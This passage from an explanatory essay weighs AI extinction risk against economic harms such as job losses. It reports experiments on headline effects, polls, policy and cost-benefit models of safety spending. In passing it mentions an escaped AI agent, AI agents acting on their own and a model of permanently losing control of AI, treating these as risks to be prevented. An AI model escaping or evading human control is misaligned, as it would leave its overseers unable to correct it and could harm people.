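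- Study 3, in June 2024, had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about existential threats, one about immediate harms and one about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

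Participants then rated statements about AI's dangers, including job losses, bias and misinformation. For each outcome, they rated how capable AI was of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed their ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P-value |
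|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
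| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four could have passed that test by luck. The adjusted P-values correct for this.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven results on immediate harm also rose, though only one of these rises was statistically significant. The seventh, in Study 2, fell by 0.42 points, which just missed the usual threshold for significance. People may have cared less about immediate harm, or it may have seemed less important by comparison right after they read about the end of humanity.

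The fall didn't appear again in Study 3. The unadjusted P-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so Study 3 had enough data to detect a fall as large as the one in Study 2. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which suggests that five headlines about extinction distract people only slightly, if at all.

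Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. This claim is more careful than the paper's title and closer to what the experiments can support.

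Survey respondents also rate job losses and bias because they are asked to, while Mollick complains that nobody raises those subjects in the first place. Someone who hasn't thought about warehouse workers for a year may still rate their problems as serious when a questionnaire mentions them. And the experiments measured the effect of a few minutes' reading, while the public has heard warnings of extinction for years.

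Individual opinions also cannot show how editors choose front-page stories or how foundations divide their budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

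### What the public fears most

Warnings from Anthropic's researchers put extinction in the news for weeks in September 2026, which allowed a rough test outside the laboratory. In a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) from March, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. By the end of September the figure was 53 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance, even though 73 per cent were now concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

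Fear for jobs had been growing before that. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026, according to trend figures from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). People are less worried about their own jobs. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 per cent of workers feared technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

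In polls that ask about several dangers at once, neither unemployment nor extinction usually ranks first. In a March 2026 YouGov survey, 84 per cent of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 per cent about its effect on privacy, but only 41 per cent that a technology would end the human race. Balara (2026) reports an April Fox News poll in which 63 per cent of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56 per cent thought it hurt job creation. Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, asked about 16 concerns and found misinformation, scams and authoritarian control at the top. Even in late September, 52 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent more about AI agents acting on their own.

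Experts don't agree on what to worry about either. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to choose the three dangers that concerned them most over the next five years. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27 per cent. Concentration of power came next with 24 per cent, and neither misaligned AI nor unemployment was in the top five.

The poll in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, is the hardest to reconcile with Mollick's view. Between 29 May and 3 June, 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but just 6 per cent named the technology among their two most important issues. Only about 2 per cent did both. Even if talk of extinction was drawing attention from jobs, extinction itself held little of voters' attention, at least before the September warnings. The poll also suggests that many people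 who call extinction "likely" in a survey don't believe it in the way they believe everyday facts, such as that their rent is due.

### Newspapers, funders and legislatures

Distraction seems most plausible in news coverage, because a front page has a fixed size and few stories would take priority over the end of humanity. But coverage of extinction could displace stories about sport or elections rather than jobs. Comparing the number of newspaper articles about AI and employment before and after 9 September 2026 would be a better test than the prominence of extinction headlines.

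Research money is easier to trace. O'Sullivan argues that donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have drawn young researchers towards superintelligence and away from present harms. Individual researchers do have to choose between topics, but the field as a whole needn't, since many of these donors would otherwise have given to malaria prevention or animal welfare. Money for present problems has also grown. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme that covers work and the economy. Nobody knows whether they would have pledged more or less if the public had never heard of superintelligence.

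O'Sullivan's best evidence comes from governments. Britain set up a taskforce in 2023 with an initial £100 million to study the most advanced AI, and he describes its mandate as centred on extreme, hypothetical risks. In 2024, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, but it also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

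O'Sullivan's American example is weaker. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strongest duties on the developers of the largest models, as he writes, but it also covered discrimination and workers' rights. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, ending its protections against both catastrophe and present harms.

California's record is mixed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. In 2025 he signed a different bill on catastrophic risk and vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. His stated objection was that the act was too broad, though the 2025 decisions taken alone might suggest that catastrophic risk had drawn attention from harm to workers.

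The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in the same Congress as a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner that would make large companies report the jobs they cut because of AI. Hawley had already introduced a bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal to test advanced systems for dangers including loss of control, so his concern about that danger plainly didn't stop him from addressing job losses. The White House has paid more attention to everyday complaints. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes a plan, adopted by Trump by March 2026, that included gestures towards child safety and electricity prices while seeking to override state regulation of AI.

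One way the critics' fear could come true is if a federal law overrode state law. For example, Congress might pass a law that dealt only with catastrophic risk and, in exchange for the industry's support, cancelled state rules on hiring software. Workers would then lose protection even if every voter still cared about both extinction and economic harm.

### Whether alarm can help

Fear of catastrophe could also have the opposite effect and create support for rules that reduce present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one danger usually strengthens concern about others. Study 1 gave this some support, since the extinction headlines also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, but the effect in Study 3 was too weak to confirm it.

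*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) replies to a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "AI doomsday". Price asks why anyone should have to choose between extinction risks and nearer-term harms. Regulators must deal with both, and he thinks a joint approach would waste less of their limited time and money. For example, a rule that makes companies report serious incidents would help officials investigate both an escaped AI agent and a wave of automated fraud.

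The public seems to support such rules. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The poll doesn't show that fear of extinction produced this support, and in March 74 per cent of Americans had already said the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) doubt that warnings of extinction move people to act. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine themselves in such a scenario, but become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Jain's poll is consistent with this argument. If they are right, warnings of extinction take less attention from present harms than Mollick fears, but also do less to win support for regulation. Campaigners who worry mainly about extinction would then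 have a practical reason to talk about employment.

But the shared benefits are smallest for the harm that concerns economic sceptics. Safety standards and incident reports can catch fraud, bias and computer attacks, but they won't help a young programmer find a first job. That would take changes to taxes, training or the cost of hiring, which legislators must debate separately. Slower development is the main exception, because it would give both safety researchers and workers more time. In September, 47 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down, and another 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

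## How to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against likely economic loss

Worrying about extinction may not make people worry less about jobs, but money spent on one problem can't be spent on the other. Economists often compare dangers by their expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. By that measure, a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million is worse than a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000, and an unlikely catastrophe can outweigh a likely recession if it is bad enough.

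People who overestimate a danger's probability, or expect it too early, will overstate its expected loss. But how much attention the danger deserves also depends on whether attention would help.

### The price of a 1 per cent risk

Comparing deaths with lost income requires a common unit. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that these figures come mainly from the extra pay people demand for dangerous work. Suppose workers want another $1,000 a year for a job with an extra one-in-10,000 annual chance of death. Then 10,000 of them together receive an extra $10 million for a risk that kills one of them on average. The figure reflects what people accept for small risks, and few if any people would accept the same sum for certain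 death.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculates that removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person. That is more than the roughly $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year, but removing the risk protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life.

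The financial crisis of 2007–08 provides a severe economic loss for comparison. Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein (2018), in *The Financial Crisis at 10*, estimated that it lowered American output by about 7 per cent for the long term. On an income of $50,000, that is $3,500 a year. They discounted future income by 5 per cent a year, meaning that a dollar next year counts for about 95 cents now. A loss of $3,500 every year then has a present value of $3,500 / 0.05 = $70,000 per American. A risk of death with probability *p* is equally bad when

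*p* × $10,000,000 = $70,000, so *p* = 0.7 per cent.

If another such crisis were certain, an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be the larger expected loss if its probability were above 0.7 per cent. If the crisis had a 50 per cent chance, that threshold would be 0.35 per cent. The table applies the same method to other losses.

| Economic loss | Present cost per American | Equally bad risk of death |
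|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million jobs paying $70,000 a year, lost for good | $6,000 | 0.06% |
| The 2007–08 crisis | $70,000 | 0.7% |
| The same 7% loss at today's incomes | $120,000 | 1.2% |

The first row assumes that AI caused the whole white-collar shortfall that the Burning Glass Institute counted. All these figures cover only the lives and incomes of people alive today, so someone can find a 1 per cent risk alarming without caring about the distant future.

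### Dates and discount rates

So far, this section has treated the catastrophe as one that could happen immediately. Preventing a later one would benefit people alive today less, because they would have fewer years left to lose, and agencies would give that benefit less weight because they discount future benefits. Shulman and Thornley report that American agencies use annual discount rates from 2 to 7 per cent.

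The next table uses Jones's example of a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, whose life is worth $7.5 million if the catastrophe comes in ten years and $5 million if it comes in twenty. The economic loss is $3,500 a year for 40 years, starting now and discounted at the same rate.

| Years until the catastrophe | Break-even probability at 2% | Break-even probability at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
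| 10 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 | 6.9% | 14% |

A catastrophe thirty years away has to be at least seven times as likely as an immediate one to outweigh the same recession. The discount rate matters less than one might expect over the first twenty years, because it shrinks both losses. Younger people have more at stake, since a ten-year-old who would otherwise live to 80 would still lose 40 years of life in a catastrophe thirty years from now.

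Economic change might also arrive more slowly than catastrophe. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects that tasks machines can't yet do will delay AI's economic benefits. But a harmful use of AI may need only one new ability, such as designing a virus. If he is right, it would be a mistake to wait for large economic effects before preparing for a catastrophe.

The threat of extinction may make people less patient. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that the discount rate should include this risk, because a benefit next year is worthless if nobody is alive to receive it. Someone who sees a 2 per cent chance of extinction every year would add about two percentage points to their discount rate. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat gives people less incentive to invest in avoiding it. This may help explain why governments underinvest, but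 it is a weak reason for them to keep doing so, especially when a measure would reduce the risk within a few years.

### How far spending reduces the risk

The next dollar should go where it does the most good, which may not be towards the largest danger. Suppose that spending $1,000 per person on AI safety would lower the risk of death from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. That reduction is worth $1,000, so the programme only breaks even. A job programme that cost the same and prevented $3,000 in lost income per person would be a better use of the money, even though unemployment was the smaller danger.

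Jones includes this in his model. His baseline is a one-off 1 per cent risk of extinction after ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. He assumes that spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. The table shows what share of its output a country should then spend each year.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
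| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The catastrophe would come after 5 years | 16.9% |
| The catastrophe would come after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Money could remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output would remove only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| As many future people count as are alive today | 29.5% |

The best amount can also be nothing. Spending is worthwhile in the model only if

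*ξ* × *T* × *W* > 1.

Here *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives, and *W* is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of output. In the baseline, their values are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, so the product is 3. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, *W* would fall to 0.12 and the product to 0.6. Each person would still face a 1 per cent risk, worth $100,000 to remove, but the country should spend nothing on reducing it.

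Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was zero in about a third of the simulations and at least 1 per cent in almost two-thirds. Gilson (2026) puts 1 per cent of American output at more than $310 billion a year. In May 2026 Jones called $100 billion a year easy to justify.

These results are better evidence for spending on safety than for spending any particular amount. The one-third figure reflects the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has measured how much risk spending a year's output would remove. The baseline would cost the United States almost $5 trillion a year, far more than today's safety researchers could use. One company's spending may also achieve little if its rivals keep racing. Jones points out that each laboratory can reason that slowing down won't prevent a disaster.

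Shulman and Thornley estimate that a specific list of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They think the measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that killed at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives on average. At a cautious $7 million per life, that benefit is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion today if it arrives only after ten years and the discount rate is 7 per cent. About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

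AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest would go to defences against disease. The calculation is therefore weak evidence for or against spending hundreds of billions on AI. On the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

### Invented probabilities

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows these probabilities. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), an earlier paper, calls its own risk values "completely made up". Multiplying an invented probability by an official value of life gives an answer that looks more reliable than it is.

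Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates needn't be accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. Someone who can't choose between 2 and 8 per cent can still be confident that the risk is above 0.7 per cent. Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the problem, since a government that spends nothing is acting as if the risk were negligible or impossible to reduce.

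This reply works less well when some forecasts are above the break-even probability and others are below it. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. If the catastrophe came in about twenty years and killed everyone, the break-even probability would be roughly 3 per cent for a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis and 0.3 per cent for the missing white-collar jobs. Both forecast risks therefore outweigh the job losses recorded so far, but only the higher one outweighs another financial crisis. The forecasts also count the death of just over a tenth of humanity as a catastrophe. If AI killed only that many, each person's risk would be about a tenth as large, and the lower forecast risk would outweigh neither loss.

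Thorstad argues that the argument from power-seeking isn't strong enough to justify international concern about existential risk from AI. If doubts about it lower the probability of catastrophe, he writes, other causes become relatively more attractive, including poverty, global health and climate change. That follows, but the size of the reduction matters. If his objections halved a 5 per cent risk to 2.5 per cent, the catastrophe would still outweigh the job losses but might no longer outweigh a financial crisis. If they reduced it to 0.1 per cent, it would outweigh neither. His objections also don't apply to some routes to catastrophe, such as a person using AI to make a weapon.

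### Tiny chances and vast futures

Expected loss can also give absurd results when the possible loss has no limit. Suppose humanity's future could contain 10<sup>19</sup> years of happy life. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving it would be worth ten billion years of life on average, which would outweigh almost anything a government could do for people today.

Longtermism holds that the most urgent priorities are those that protect the long-run future. Shulman and Thornley think a government that fully accepted this view might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, whose residents would train to restart civilisation. Because voters would reject this, Shulman and Thornley recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis based on what citizens would pay, which limits how large a loss the analysis can count. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a one-in-a-billion risk of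 death is worth one cent per person.

High estimates of risk can weaken the case for saving the long-run future. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) reports Thorstad's advice that people who want to reduce existential risk should stop trying to convince others that it is already high. If every century brought a 20 per cent chance of extinction, surviving this one would give humanity only four more centuries on average, compared with almost a thousand if the chance were 0.1 per cent. But the advice matters only to people who rest their case on the distant future, because someone who might die in the next ten years has more reason to act when the risk is higher.

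### Aversion to risk

Some people would rather have 30 extra years of healthy life for certain than a 50 per cent chance of 100, even though the gamble averages 50 years. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) considers this preference reasonable and asks what follows if longtermists share it.

In Pettigrew's example, humanity might flourish for a billion years or suffer terribly for a billion years. The happy future has a probability of one in 100,000, which makes it a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Preventing extinction makes both futures slightly more likely, which is a clear improvement on average. But someone sufficiently averse to risk gives extra weight to the worst outcome and might prefer extinction. Many readers will take this as a sign that something is wrong with the longtermist's values, and Pettigrew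 doesn't say what they should conclude.

His argument depends on a vast future that might be worse than extinction. It doesn't apply to a comparison between dying in ten years and losing 7 per cent of one's income, where extinction is the worst outcome. In that comparison, risk aversion usually favours paying more for safety, as when people buy insurance.

Jones's 2023 paper shows how much these attitudes matter. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. If extra income loses its value faster, as Jones assumes in his later spending model, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4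 per cent risk of extinction.

The acceptable risk is higher if AI also lengthens lives. In another version of the model, the risk comes all at once and the AI delivers the same rapid growth. With the more cautious attitude to money, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent, or 29 per cent if the AI would also halve the death rate. Slowing AI down could therefore mean more deaths as well as lower incomes. But Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has lowered the risk.

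### People harmed now and losses hidden by averages

Expected loss takes no account of who caused a harm. If a company's hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, the company owes her a remedy now, whatever the risk of a catastrophe in 2050. A sensible approach is to remedy such wrongs first, then compare expected losses when deciding how to spend the remaining money. That would leave plenty for safety, since $100 billion a year is about a third of 1 per cent of American output. A catastrophe might also kill the applicant, so work to prevent it helps protect people alive today.

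A more serious difficulty with using an average loss is that the harm depends on how the loss is distributed. A loss of $70,000 per person could mean that nine people lose nothing and the tenth loses $700,000. On the more cautious assumption about money in Jones's papers, losing 70 per cent of your income is about 31 times as bad as losing 7 per cent. Concentrating the loss on one person in ten therefore makes it about three times as harmful overall, and raises the break-even probability from 0.7 per cent to a little over 2 per cent.

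Governments can deal with this by giving more weight to losses that fall on a few people or on the poor. They can also compensate those people, which they can't do for people who die. Averages hide disagreement about the catastrophe too. According to the 2023 paper, poorer people have more to gain from growth and would accept more risk to get it. In its model, the average American values a year of life at six times their annual consumption, while someone who consumes half as much values it at two and a half times theirs. Valuing every life at $10 million treats rich and poor equally, but it disregards how much risk poorer people might choose to take.

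### Shared measures and forced choices

Some measures reduce both kinds of loss. Better vaccines and earlier detection of new diseases would help against both viruses designed with AI and ordinary pandemics. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the disease measures they list would cost. Even someone who thinks AI will never kill anyone should support these measures, though they would not help workers replaced by software.

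Allocating computing power is a harder choice. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its chips between serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. More chips for safety must come from one of the other two uses. Taking them from customers reduces services now, while taking them from research on stronger models delays both those models and the extra chips that customers could use once that research ends.

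In Gan's main example, customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress. The chance of permanently losing control of AI then falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. These scenarios are assumptions, not forecasts, and they would justify a large sacrifice by customers only if safety research works about as well as Gan assumes.

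Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. The tax would also make automation more expensive, which might help some workers keep their jobs. But the government would still have to choose between spending the revenue on safety research and using it to support people who have lost their jobs.
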